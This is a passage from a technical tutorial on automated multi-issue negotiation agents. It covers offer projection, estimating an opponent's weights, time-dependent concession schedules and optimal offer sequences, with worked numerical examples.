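| 20 | 14.2 | 48.0 | 27.6 |
| 40 | 22.8 | 70.3 | 34.4 |
| 80 | 35.2 | 72.3 | 44.5 |

An agent that picks at random sends any offer with the required utility. Its loss was fairly small, between 3 and 6 per cent of the largest possible loss, but the combination in the first column of results did better at every pace. When both agents used the faster variant at these fixed paces, the results were usually worse than with random picking. This is because each agent needs steady responses from the other to tell which direction is good, and two agents that both experiment disturb those responses. An agent rarely knows which method its opponent uses, so the faster variant is risky.

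The rows matter as much as the columns. The faster the customer conceded, the more value the parties left unclaimed, because searching takes rounds of negotiation and they reached a deal before the search had got far.

### Projection when the other side's utility is unknown

If both agents use orthogonal search, each one repeatedly projects the other's latest offer onto its own set of acceptable offers. When the issues are continuous and utility is a weighted sum of scores, the projection has a simple formula. The offer closest to a received offer z that has utility a for the agent is

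z + (a − U(z)) / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²) × (w₁, w₂, …, wₘ)

provided that no score ends up outside the range from 0 to 1. The agent starts from what the other side proposed and raises each issue in proportion to its own weight on it. This is why the method makes trades: it asks for most on the issues that matter most to the agent.

For example, suppose only price and warranty are still open, each valued from 0 (best for the dealer) to 1 (best for the school). The school's weights are 0.7 for price and 0.3 for warranty, and the dealer's are the reverse. Both agents hold their aspiration level at 0.6. The dealer opens at 0 on both issues, and the school replies with 0.72 on price and 0.31 on warranty, which is worth 0.6 to the school and 0.566 to the dealer. The dealer projects this offer onto the line of offers worth 0.6 to itself and sends the result, 0.71 on price and 0.27 on warranty. The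 school's next two offers are worth 0.582 and 0.591 to the dealer, and still 0.6 to the school.

The offers approach 0.75 on price and 0.25 on warranty, where both sides get 0.6, but never reach that point. A small concession is enough to close the deal, since the dealer accepts the school's third offer if its aspiration level drops to 0.59. Both sides would have done better with 1 on price and 0 on warranty, which gives each of them 0.7. If both agents had kept their aspiration levels at 0.69, their offers would have converged on 0.975 and 0.025, very near that better deal. Projection finds a deal that meets both aspiration levels, so how good the deal is depends on how high those levels are.

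Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, prove that this kind of strategy leads to an agreement even when no agent knows anything about the others' utilities. The proof holds for any number of agents and issues and for any concession rule, as long as every agent is willing to concede down to its reservation value. It assumes that the issues are continuous, that the utility functions are strictly concave (each further improvement adds less than the one before), and that the zone of agreement is more than a single point or line. In their simulations on randomly generated problems, the outcomes were close to Nash's solution. The school's actual options are discrete, so the proof does not guarantee that its agent will reach an agreement.

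### Package offers and issue-by-issue concession

The same paper explains why this needs a proof. An agent that concedes all the way to its limit is certain to get a deal, if one exists, when there is a single issue but not when there are several. Suppose the school comes down to its reservation value of 0.35 and offers 7,200 euros, three weeks and 24 months, which is worth 0.35 to the dealer. If the dealer's reservation value is 0.4, it refuses, although eleven of the 27 possible offers would be acceptable to both sides.

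Agents can avoid this problem by negotiating each issue separately, with its own limit. They are then sure of a deal if their ranges overlap on every issue. Zheng and colleagues note that this approach is also mathematically more convenient. However, the agents can no longer trade one issue for another. Because the 1998 tactics of Faratin, Sierra and Jennings treated each issue separately, an agent could only concede, making offers that were worse for itself. Their 2002 paper set out to fix this weakness.

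In the school example, if each side insists on at least the middle option on every issue, the only possible deal is the even split. If each side insists only on an overall utility of 0.5, six deals are possible, including the one worth 0.65 to both. The owners have the same minimum overall utility in both cases, but the per-issue minimums prevent them from accepting a worse result on one issue in exchange for a better one on another.

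Settling the issues one at a time causes a similar loss. If the parties first agree on 6,600 euros, they can no longer reach the deal at 6,000 euros, three weeks and no warranty, which is worth 0.65 to each. The best roughly even deal left is one week and no warranty, worth 0.55 to the school and 0.60 to the dealer. The school loses 240 euros and the dealer 300 because they fixed the price before either knew what concessions a different price could bring on the other issues. An agent should therefore send complete packages and keep every issue open until the whole package is agreed.

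Negotiating one issue at a time still has advantages. People can follow it more easily, and an issue that is worth little to both sides can be settled early. When the parties give the issues the same weights, bargaining over each one separately loses nothing.

### Inferring weights by counting

The more an agent learns about the other side's weights, the better it can choose among its packages. It learns about them mainly from the offers it receives. An agent that has to concede will normally start with the issues it cares about least, so an issue on which the other side rarely moves probably matters to that side.

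A common way of using this is frequency counting. The agent starts with equal weights for the other side. Each time a new offer arrives, it compares it with the previous one, adds a small amount to the weight of every issue that has not changed, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose the dealer has sent these four offers:

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
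| 1 | 7,200 | 5 weeks | none |
| 2 | 6,600 | 5 weeks | none |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5 weeks | none |
| 4 | 6,000 | 3 weeks | none |

Across the three comparisons, price stayed the same once, delivery twice and warranty all three times. If the agent adds 0.1 to an issue's weight each time it stayed the same, the raw weights are 0.433, 0.533 and 0.633, and dividing by their total of 1.6 gives 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. The dealer's true weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The estimate gets the order right but makes the differences too small. It is still accurate enough to choose correctly between the two offers at 0.65.

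*ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent built for competition that updates a frequency-based scheme with every offer it receives. Later in the negotiation, the agent uses the result to decide when to concede.

The same counting can go wrong when it is also used to score the options. The dealer reached 6,000 euros quickly and offered it twice, but offered the other two prices only once each. A simple count would therefore make 6,000 euros the dealer's favourite price, when it is the worst of the three for the dealer. If the other side's preferred direction on an issue is obvious, as with price, the agent should fix it in advance. Otherwise, the agent can give more weight to early offers, which the other side made while it was still asking for what it wanted.

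The weight estimate also fails against several kinds of opponent. One that keeps repeating its opening offer adds the same amount to every issue, so the estimate stays at equal weights. One that varies its offers at random makes issues with few options look important, because an issue with two options stays the same half of the time by chance, while one with ten options does so only a tenth of the time. An opponent that knows about the counting can hold firm on an issue it doesn't care about and later trade it for something valuable.

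### Inferring weights with Bayes' rule

The other standard method is to list several candidate weightings and update the probability of each. The agent needs an assumption about how demanding the other side is in each round, because only then can it judge how well an offer fits a candidate. Suppose the school's agent has three candidates for the dealer's weights and starts with a probability of one third for each. It expects the dealer's offers in round 3 to be worth about 0.8 to the dealer, with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 0.15. Then the third offer in the table arrives, 6,000 euros, five weeks and no warranty:

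| Candidate (price, delivery, warranty) | Offer's utility to the dealer | Relative likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty matters most (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Price matters most (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Each candidate's relative likelihood compares its fit with a perfect match. Dividing each relative likelihood by the sum of them all gives the new probabilities. Averaging the candidates in proportion to these probabilities gives estimated weights of 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42. This estimate, from one offer, is about as good as the frequency count's estimate from four.

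The agent learns this quickly because it assumes how fast the dealer will concede. If it had expected the dealer to be down to 0.5 by round 3, the agent would have assigned a probability of 0.60 to the candidate that ranks price highest and only 0.08 to the true one after the same offer. A dealer that cares about the warranty and concedes slowly can send exactly the same offer as a dealer that cares about price and concedes fast. Somefun and colleagues gave this as one reason not to model opponents, since an agent has to separate concessions from trade-offs before it can learn from either. Predicting the other side's pace is a separate problem.

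The candidate types are a second weak point. Zheng and colleagues point out that Bayesian updating applies only when the other agent belongs to one of the assumed types, and that if none is close to the truth, more offers just make the agent more confident in the least bad one. Faratin and colleagues objected that the starting probabilities may be wrong and that the agent has no chance to correct them in one-off encounters. They suggested using similarity to set those probabilities and Bayes' rule to update them.

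How much to trust either estimate depends on the number of rounds. When programs exchange thousands of offers, counting has plenty of data. With a deadline of six rounds, the agent sees at most six offers, some of which may be repeats, so it makes more sense for it to start from what its owner knows about the business (a dealer in refurbished laptops probably dislikes long warranties) and adjust only a little in response to the offers.

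### When there are too many offers to list

All these rules assume that the agent can look through its possible offers, which is easy when there are 27. Ten issues with ten options each give ten billion offers. Scoring each of them once at a million per second would take almost three hours, and Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues note that small devices lack the storage for the results.

Randomly sampling offers is faster than scoring them all, but the sample is likely to miss the high-utility offers the agent needs in the early rounds. Suppose the ten issues have equal weights and the scores of each issue's options are evenly spaced. Only about one offer in 108,000 then has a utility of 0.9 or more for the agent, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

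With additive utility functions, the agent doesn't need to sample. It can go through the issues one at a time and record, for every level of its own utility reached so far, the combination of options with the highest estimated utility for the other side. If it rounds its own utility on each issue to the nearest thousandth, this takes about 100,000 steps for the ten issues, and its total utility is off by at most 0.005. The result covers every aspiration level, so the agent only has to repeat the calculation when its estimate of the other side's weights changes.

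If issues interact, this shortcut does not work in its simple form, and evolutionary search becomes attractive. The method of Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues prepares a stock of offers and breeds new ones during the negotiation. Suppose the school's last offer was 6,000 euros, one week and a 12-month warranty, and the dealer's was 7,200 euros, five weeks and no warranty. Combining the school's price and delivery with the dealer's warranty terms gives 6,000 euros, one week and no warranty, worth 0.80 to the school and 0.50 to the dealer. Combining the dealer's price with the school's delivery and warranty gives an offer worth only 0.40 to the school, so its agent discards it for now.

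The offspring contain pieces of what the other side asked for, so they are more likely to interest it than a random offer. The agent also learns about the other side's preferences without explicitly estimating any weights. In the experiments, the method beat similarity rules that sampled the same number of offers, but all before the negotiation began.

### Whether to repeat an offer or vary it

Suppose the school sends 6,600 euros, one week and 12 months, and the dealer, whose aspiration level is 0.5, rejects it. Sending the same offer again works only if the dealer's aspiration level has dropped to 0.35. The school's other offer at 0.65 would be accepted immediately. So an agent with several offers at about the same level should normally try them all before it concedes, starting with the ones it expects the other side to like most.

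Some protocols let an agent send several offers in one turn. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues allow up to k offers, and the other side can accept any one of them. Sending several makes it more likely that one suits the other side and gives each side more evidence about the other. If the school sends both of its 0.65 offers together and the dealer accepts the one without a warranty, the school learns that price probably makes up less than half of the dealer's weight, which is useful for the next purchase.

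Varied offers also reveal the agent's own trade-offs, because a careful opponent can notice that they all have about the same utility for the agent. The opponent can use this to look for joint gains or to work out how much the school would pay for early delivery.

Repeating an offer makes sense late in the negotiation, when the agent has few new offers left and the other side's demands have fallen. The most promising offer to repeat may be one that the other side made. Suppose the dealer offers 6,000 euros, five weeks and no warranty in one round, and 6,600 euros, three weeks and no warranty in the next. The dealer has conceded, since its own utility falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but the school's utility also falls, from 0.50 to 0.40. The school's agent should remember the first offer and send it back once its own aspiration level has fallen to 0.5. The dealer was willing to accept that deal earlier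 and has lowered its demands since, so it has little reason to refuse.

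## Setting a concession schedule by the clock

All the rules for picking a counter-offer start from an aspiration level, so the agent needs some way of setting it. The simplest is to let the level depend only on how much of the negotiation has passed, whatever the other side does. Faratin and colleagues call this a time-dependent tactic. The owner has to choose an opening level, a target value and a shape, and the aspiration level at time t is then

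A(t) = opening − (opening − target) × F(t)

Time t runs from 0 at the agent's first offer to 1 when it reaches its target. F(t) is the share of the planned concession that the agent has made by time t, so it rises from 0 to 1. An agent that opens in round 1 and reaches its target in round N sends N offers with N − 1 steps between them, so in round n it is at t = (n − 1)/(N − 1).

### Polynomial and exponential curves

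The polynomial form is F(t) = t^(1/β), where β is the shape parameter. At β = 1 the schedule is linear. With β below 1 the agent concedes mostly late. Negotiation researchers call this strategy Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for opening with his final offer. An agent with β above 1 concedes mostly early and is called a Conceder.

The exponential form is F(t) = (1 − γ^(−t)) / (1 − γ^(−1)), where γ is a positive number. This is scaled geometric concession. Suppose the agent takes K steps to its target. Step n + 1 then adds

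γ^(−n/K) × (1 − γ^(−1/K)) / (1 − γ^(−1))

to the share conceded. Only the first factor changes from step to step, so each concession is γ^(−1/K) times the one before. To halve the concession at every step over five steps, the owner sets γ = 2⁵ = 32. To double it, the owner sets γ = 1/32. As γ approaches 1 the steps become equal, so this form also has a linear case, although a program must handle it separately because the formula gives 0/0 at exactly 1.

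These are the school's aspiration levels over six rounds if it opens at 1.00 and has a target of 0.40:

| Schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, steps double (γ = 1/32) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial, β = 0.5 (Boulware) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial, β = 2 (Conceder) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
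| Geometric, steps halve (γ = 32) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

With only 27 possible offers, some of these steps don't change the agent's offer. The school's second-best offer is worth 0.90 to it, so on the top row its agent sends the same offer three times before conceding.

The 1998 paper writes both forms differently, and the difference matters to anyone who copies them. A buyer's offer on an issue is its minimum plus a share α(t) of the distance to its maximum, which is its reservation price. The share starts at a constant κ and ends at 1:

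- **Polynomial:** α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × t^(1/β)
- **Exponential:** α(t) = exp((1 − t)^β × ln κ)

At β = 1 the polynomial is linear, but the exponential becomes κ^(1 − t), which is geometric. With κ = 1/32 and five steps, α goes from 1/32 to 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. These values match the top row of the table, with γ equal to κ. Since κ is below 1, the exponential's steps always grow at β = 1. At other values of β, the ratio between successive steps is not constant.

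Faratin and colleagues kept both families because they produce very different concession patterns. For a small β, an agent using the exponential form waits longer before it starts conceding. With κ = 0.05 and β = 0.5, for example, an agent halfway to the deadline has conceded 29 per cent of the range under the polynomial form but only 12 per cent under the exponential.

### The opening level and the target

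Opening at 1.0 loses the agent only a round if the other side refuses and makes a counter-offer. With a short deadline, though, an agent may prefer to open with something the other side could conceivably accept. Faratin and colleagues let the agent learn from experience the constant that sets its opening offer.

In the 1998 formulas every schedule ends at the reservation value, which makes the agent easy to exploit. Suppose the printer seller has six rounds and a linear schedule from 110 euros down to its limit of 70. Its first two offers are 110 and 102. A buyer that knows the deadline and suspects a linear schedule can subtract four more steps of 8 euros and work out that the last offer will be 70. If the buyer waits for that offer, the seller ends up no better off than if it had sold to the other dealer. To predict a curved schedule, the buyer needs another offer or two, or some experience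 with the same agent.

A target above the reservation value limits this loss, but the agent then misses deals between the two. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes an agent that deliberately makes this trade-off for freight brokers, who hire truck carriers to move other companies' goods. The broker's offers rise from a floor towards a target rate set by a pricing model, and a higher maximum rate serves only as a walk-away limit. The agent accepts a carrier's rate if it is no higher than the broker's next offer, so the broker never pays more than the target unless the target moves.

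### The last round

The agent should usually reach its target a little before the deadline. In the alternating-offers protocol, the party that moves second in each round cannot usefully counter-offer in round N, because the other side has no move left to accept it. In the printer haggle, the buyer moves second, so it should reach its target in round N − 1, when it makes its last useful offer. It can still accept the seller's offer in round N.

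When there are several issues, reaching the target level early also gives the agent a round or two to try more than one offer there. But the agent also reaches every level on the way down sooner, and may settle for less than the other side would have given.

### The shape

There is a strong argument for extreme Boulware, in which the agent concedes only at its own deadline. If the other side also concedes by the clock, nothing the agent does will change the other side's offers, so conceding early gains it nothing. Waiting lets it see the best offer the other side will make. *AAPPeC* (2015), which models bargaining over the price of consumers' personal data, cites a 2008 result that such waiting is the dominant time-dependent strategy, meaning that it is best whatever time-dependent strategy the other side uses.

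The argument for waiting to concede assumes that the opponent concedes by the clock. An opponent that reciprocates concessions will not move while the agent stands still. Waiting also makes a deal depend on the final exchange, so one lost message or miscounted round ends the negotiation without a deal. The number of rounds that linear and geometric schedules need to close a given gap is a separate calculation, which matters more as the deadline gets shorter.

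The literature disagrees about how the width of the range should affect the schedule. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware tactics presume a narrow range, so that even the final offer is close to the first. Nguyen and colleagues instead use Boulware tactics on wide ranges. They set β = 3 / s, where s is the gap between floor and target as a percentage of the floor. A 2 per cent gap gives β = 1.5, a mild Conceder, while a 15 per cent gap gives β = 0.2, which is strongly Boulware. They reason that on a narrow range the broker can save very little by holding firm, while failing to find a truck is expensive.

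The simulations covered 115,125 negotiations over synthetic loads, most of them against five scripted types of carrier. One type barely moves until round 7 of 10, and another walks away if the broker is too slow. On medium and wide ranges, the formula saved the broker at least as much as the best fixed shapes. On narrow ranges, it conceded quickly to close the deal.

How an agent counts rounds can matter as much as β. Nguyen and colleagues set t in their curve to the round number divided by the total number of rounds, so a ten-round negotiation starts at t = 0.1. With β = 3, which they use for narrow ranges, the first offer is already 46 per cent of the way to the target.

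### When the target moves

If a pricing model revises the target during a negotiation, the agent can end up taking back a concession. Suppose a broker has a floor of 2,000 dollars, a target of 2,060 and ten rounds. The gap is 3 per cent, so β = 1 and the offer in round 5 is 2,030. Fuel prices then jump and the target rises to 2,300, a gap of 15 per cent, so β falls to 0.2. The new curve gives 2,000 + 0.6⁵ × 300, or 2,023 dollars, in round 6. The broker is now prepared to pay much more, but its offer has dropped by 7 dollars, which a carrier would take as bad faith.

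The remedy in the paper is to keep a second counter for the position on the curve:

1. Find the point on the new curve that matches the last offer. Here 30 dollars is a tenth of the new range, which the curve reaches at position 6.3.
2. Round up to 7 and continue from there, capping offers at the target.

The broker then offers 2,050 in round 6, 2,098 in round 7, 2,177 in round 8 and 2,300 in round 9. If the new target is below the last offer, the broker repeats the last offer until the end. Nguyen and colleagues prove that offers under this rule never go backwards, however often the target changes, and their simulations contained no retractions.

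### Resources other than time, and mixtures

Time is one of several resources an agent can run out of. In the resource-dependent tactics of Faratin and colleagues, the share conceded is κ + (1 − κ) × e^(−r), where r measures the scarce resource. If r is the number of other parties still negotiating with the agent and κ is 0, the agent concedes 5 per cent of its range when there are three such parties, 37 per cent when there is one, and its whole range when there are none. A related tactic keeps the time curve but moves the deadline later when there are more partners and earlier when exchanges run longer.

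An agent can also combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the values they produce. Suppose a time-dependent tactic gives 0.80, a tactic that imitates the opponent gives 0.60, and the agent gives the first tactic three times the weight of the second. It asks for 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. The weights can change during the negotiation. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, reserve the word "strategy" for the way an agent changes them. For example, an agent can change pace smoothly as time runs out by gradually shifting weight from a Boulware tactic to a Conceder tactic. The 1998 experiments tested only pure tactics, so they provide no evidence that mixtures do better.

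### A published specification

Many commercial rules are simpler than any of these curves. IAB Tech Lab's *Negotiation Protocol* documents an agent that sells advertising space and comes from a standards body for online advertising. It limits the number of rounds, the concession per round and the total concession, and all three limits depend on what kind of buyer is asking. The last two columns follow from the limits if the list price is 12 dollars and the agent always concedes as much as it may:

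| Buyer | Rounds | Cap per round | Total cap | Lowest price | Reached in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 | 3% | 8% | 11.04 | 3 |
| Seat | 4 | 4% | 12% | 10.56 | 3 |
| Agency | 5 | 5% | 15% | 10.20 | 3 |
| Advertiser | 6 | 6% | 20% | 9.60 | 4 |

This is a linear schedule that reaches its target before the deadline for every buyer except the public. In the documentation's example, an agency offers $8.50, and the seller comes down by 5 per cent of the list price to $11.40. The agency offers $10.00, and the seller counters with $10.80. The agency then offers $10.50, and the seller accepts because the gap is only $0.30. The seller would also have accepted under the rule of taking any offer better than its own next one, which could have been $10.20.

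In the example, the total cap keeps the seller's offers well above the product's floor price of 8 dollars. An agency that can pay at most 10 dollars therefore gets no deal, even though that price is 2 dollars above the floor.

### The objection from equilibrium theory

Game theory suggests that the two sides should agree at once instead of haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with no limit on the number of rounds. The pie keeps only a fraction d of its value each time they fail to agree, and each player knows everything about the other. The first player should ask for 1/(1 + d) of the pie, and the second should accept. With d = 0.9, the shares are 0.526 and 0.474. The second player could refuse and ask for 0.526 itself in the next round, but that share would be worth only 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474, so it gains nothing by waiting.

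A deadline changes how the players split the pie, but they still agree in the first round. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) describes a version in which the players must agree within n rounds while the pie shrinks. Suppose there are three rounds, the pie is worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and player A proposes in rounds 1 and 3. In round 3, A would take all 0.81. In round 2, B would therefore have to give A 0.81 and could keep 0.09. So in round 1, A offers B 0.09 and keeps 0.91, and B accepts. By this logic, no rational player makes an offer it expects the other side to refuse.

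The calculation works backwards from what each player would accept, and a negotiating agent does not have those numbers. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (Pittl, Mach and Schikuta, 2025) reviews agents that negotiate cloud computing contracts, and it leaves out game-theoretic approaches because they often assume that each party's information is public. Theorists have also solved some cases with private information, such as one uncertain reservation price and a deadline, but an agent can rely on such a solution only if the other side follows it too.

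A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit can gain by lowering its price in steps. Suppose a house seller would accept as little as $250,000, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $250,000 to $300,000. The best single offer is $275,000, which the buyer accepts half the time, so the seller's expected gain over its own limit is $12,500. With two offers, $283,333 and then $266,667, the expected gain rises to $16,667 if the buyer accepts the first price within its limit. The first offer earns more from a buyer with a high limit, and the second can still lead to a sale if the limit is lower. If the seller knew the buyer's limit, it would need only one offer.

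### Computing a best schedule for one issue

Most schedules are rules of thumb, but a few researchers have tried to calculate the best one. In *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues assume a bidder that ignores the other side's offers and an acceptor that takes anything better than its reservation value. The bidder does not know that value and treats every possible value as equally likely.

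The bidder works backwards from the last round. Let U be the utility it expects if the other side rejects the current offer, which in the last round is its reservation value. If the bidder asks for a utility of x, the other side accepts with probability 1 − x, so the bidder's expected utility is U + (x − U)(1 − x). The best x is halfway between U and 1. The expected utility at that x is the value of having one round left, which serves as U for the round before, and so on.

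For the house, these are the best offers with different numbers of rounds left:

| Rounds left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer (dollars) | 275,000 | 281,250 | 284,766 | 288,754 | 293,055 | 299,060 |

The seller makes most of its concession at the end, so this is a Boulware schedule. The seller never offers its own limit, even in the last round. A better alternative raises every offer. If the seller could get 270,000 elsewhere, its last two offers would be 287,250 and 285,000 instead of 281,250 and 275,000.

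The calculation has a flaw that the paper partly concedes. It gives the buyer a fresh chance of accepting in each round, as if its limit were drawn again every time. In reality a buyer who refused 288,754 will probably refuse 287,086 too. Baarslag and colleagues note that the bidder learns nothing from rejections and so overestimates its prospects, and more so the more rounds there are. The schedule itself is affected as well. If the buyer's limit stays fixed and it accepts the first price within that limit, the best schedule goes down in equal steps, and with five offers the steps are a sixth of the range:

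| | Baarslag and colleagues | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | 288,754 | 291,667 |
| Offer 2 | 287,086 | 283,333 |
| Offer 3 | 284,766 | 275,000 |
| Offer 4 | 281,250 | 266,667 |
| Offer 5 | 275,000 | 258,333 |
| Expected gain if the buyer accepts the first price it can afford | 16,889 | 20,833 |
| Expected gain if the buyer waits for the last offer | 12,500 | 6,944 |

The linear schedule is better against a buyer who is easily satisfied, but much worse against one who has guessed that the price will fall. The Boulware schedule loses less when the buyer waits because less is left to concede. An owner who expects experienced opponents therefore has a good reason to prefer the Boulware schedule, even though the derivation is wrong for a fixed limit.

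Baarslag and colleagues tested the calculated schedule in negotiations over how to split a pie, lasting 1 to 100 rounds. Its opponents were six existing strategies, including the top three agents of the 2012 ANAC competition, and they could only accept or refuse its offers. The schedule got significantly more utility than any of the six did in the same position. Its lead was greatest with a single round, because several of the others kept asking for a high utility when they had almost no offers left. The comparison included a Boulware and a Conceder schedule but no linear one, so it doesn't show whether the calculated schedule would beat one.

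### Computing a best sequence of offers

When a negotiation covers several issues, the agent has a list of possible offers and can estimate the probability that the other side will accept each one. In *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues show how to pick the best offers for a given number of rounds.

They first prove that an agent should send the offers it picks in decreasing order of its own utility, regardless of the probabilities. The order only matters if the other side would accept more than one of the offers, and then the agent wants the other side to see the one the agent prefers first. This holds even if acceptances depend on each other, as they do with a fixed limit.

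Choosing the offers is harder, since checking every possible sequence takes far too long. The Greedy Concession Algorithm starts with the best single offer and then repeatedly adds whichever offer raises the expected utility most, until there is one for each round. It then sorts the offers and sends them in that order. The paper proves that this gives the best sequence, as long as the probabilities are right and one refusal doesn't change the probability of the next.

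This version leaves out the reservation value, which Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, add with an algorithm called MIA-RVelous. It works in the same greedy way but counts the reservation value as what the agent gets if every offer fails. In their example Bo can make one suggestion for dinner with Ace:

| Restaurant | Bo's utility | Chance that Ace accepts | Expected utility, no backup | Expected utility, backup worth 0.2 |
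|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has no backup meal, Bo should suggest fast food. If there is a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, Bo should suggest sushi, because Bo now loses less if the suggestion is refused. If Bo can make two suggestions, the first should be sushi, and the second should be Italian if there is a backup and fast food if there isn't.

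The same thing happens in the laptop negotiation. Suppose the school can make only one offer and treats the dealer's utility for an offer as the probability that the dealer will accept it. Without another quote, the school's best offer is the one worth 0.65 to each side, which has an expected utility of 0.42. If it can fall back on the other dealer's quote, worth 0.35 to the school, its best offer is the one worth 0.80 to itself and 0.50 to the dealer. That offer has an expected utility of 0.575, compared with 0.545 for the even offer.

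Baarslag and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm in four scenarios with 27 to 1,600 possible offers and deadlines of 5 to 25 rounds. The opponent accepted each offer with a probability equal to its own utility for it, and the algorithm knew these probabilities while its competitors did not. With 15 rounds, it averaged a utility of 0.95 in the largest scenario, against 0.85 to 0.89 for three ANAC winners and a linear schedule. In the smallest scenario it tied with the best of them at 0.88, because 15 rounds are enough to try more than half of the 27 offers. Its lead was larger with shorter deadlines. A good estimate of the other side can therefore help a lot when rounds are scarce, but a real agent would have a worse estimate. Florijn and colleagues prove that their algorithm is optimal under similar assumptions and report no experiments.

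Both algorithms are fast enough for thousands of offers but too slow for ten billion. The running time of MIA-RVelous, for example, grows with the number of rounds times the square of the number of offers. Their weakest assumption is again that refusals are unrelated. If the dealer turns down an offer worth 0.50 to it, it will almost certainly turn down one worth 0.25. An agent can partly correct for this by lowering the acceptance probabilities after each refusal and running the greedy algorithm again before its next offer.

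## Linear or geometric concession when rounds are limited

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 euros. Each opens by demanding all of it, then lowers its demand round by round towards its reservation value. A deal is possible once the two demands add up to 100 euros or less. A little algebra gives the round in which two schedules meet, so we can directly compare equal steps with steps of constant ratio.

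The opening demands count as round 0, and N rounds of concession follow. Z is a fraction of the total, so reservation values of 45 euros on both sides give Z = 0.1.

### Two linear agents

A linear agent with reservation value r, as a fraction of the total, demands 1 − (1 − r) × n/N in round n. The distances the two agents have to travel, 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂, add up to 1 + Z. The sum of their demands is therefore

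2 − (1 + Z) × n/N

and it falls to 1 at round **n = N/(1 + Z)**. (With more parties the sum has more terms and reaches 1 later.) With ten rounds and a zone of 0.5 this gives 6.7, so the agents can agree in round 7. As the zone gets narrower, the meeting point moves towards round N but never past it.

Taking turns can shift the agreement by one move, but the deal still falls in the round that the formula gives. Suppose both reservation values are 25 and the seller moves first in each round. At the start of round 7, the buyer's last demand is 55, which would leave the seller 45. The seller refuses because its own next demand is 47.5. That demand leaves the buyer 52.5, more than the 47.5 it was about to ask for, so the buyer accepts. With other numbers, the seller would have accepted the buyer's last offer at the start of the round.

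### Two fixed-fraction agents

An agent that gives up a share p of its remaining distance in every round demands r + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ. Two such agents demand (1 − Z) + (1 + Z)(1 − p)ⁿ between them, which falls to 1 at round

**n = ln((1 + Z)/Z) / −ln(1 − p)**

This formula does not include N, so the agents concede at the same pace whether they have ten rounds or a thousand. They need more rounds as the zone narrows. At p = 20 per cent, they meet at round 4.9 for a zone of 0.5, 8.03 for 0.2, 10.7 for 0.1 and 13.6 for 0.05. With a zone of 0.2, their demands in round 8 add up to 100.13 euros, 13 cents too much, so they need a ninth round.

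*Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences*, which simulates a shop bargaining with customers over bundles of goods, uses a rule of this kind. The customer opens at half her valuation of the bundle and the shop at one and a half times its own. The gap between each side's bid and its valuation is then multiplied by exp(−0.03) every round, so it shrinks by about 3 per cent. If the customer values a bundle at 100 and the shop at 80, she is offering 63 and the shop is asking 110 in round 10, and their bids cross in round 51. This slow pace is no problem if the talks can go on for as long as necessary, but with a limit of ten rounds the same agents would almost never trade.

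### Two scaled geometric agents

By round n, a scaled geometric agent with ratio q has made a share (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q^N) of its planned concession. Two of these agents meet when that share reaches 1/(1 + Z), which happens at round

**n = ln((1 + Z)/(Z + q^N)) / −ln q**

These are the first whole rounds in which a deal is possible, with N = 10:

| Zone Z | Linear | Fixed fraction, 20% | Scaled geometric, ratio 0.8 |
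|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | no deal (needs 11) | 8 |
| 0.05 | 10 | no deal (needs 14) | 9 |

If the opening demands use up round 1, leaving nine rounds for concessions, the linear and scaled columns stay the same, and every fixed-fraction entry moves one round later.

The last two columns describe nearly the same behaviour. In both, each concession is 0.8 times the one before, but the scaled agent's concessions are all 1.12 times as large as the fixed-fraction agent's. In the first round, the scaled agent gives up 22.4 per cent of its distance and the fixed-fraction agent 20 per cent. This difference is enough to turn two failures into deals with a round or two to spare. After ten rounds, the fixed-fraction agent still has 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7 per cent, of its distance left to concede. Two such agents end with demands that add up to 101.8 euros when the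 zone is 0.1 and 106.3 euros when it is 0.05.

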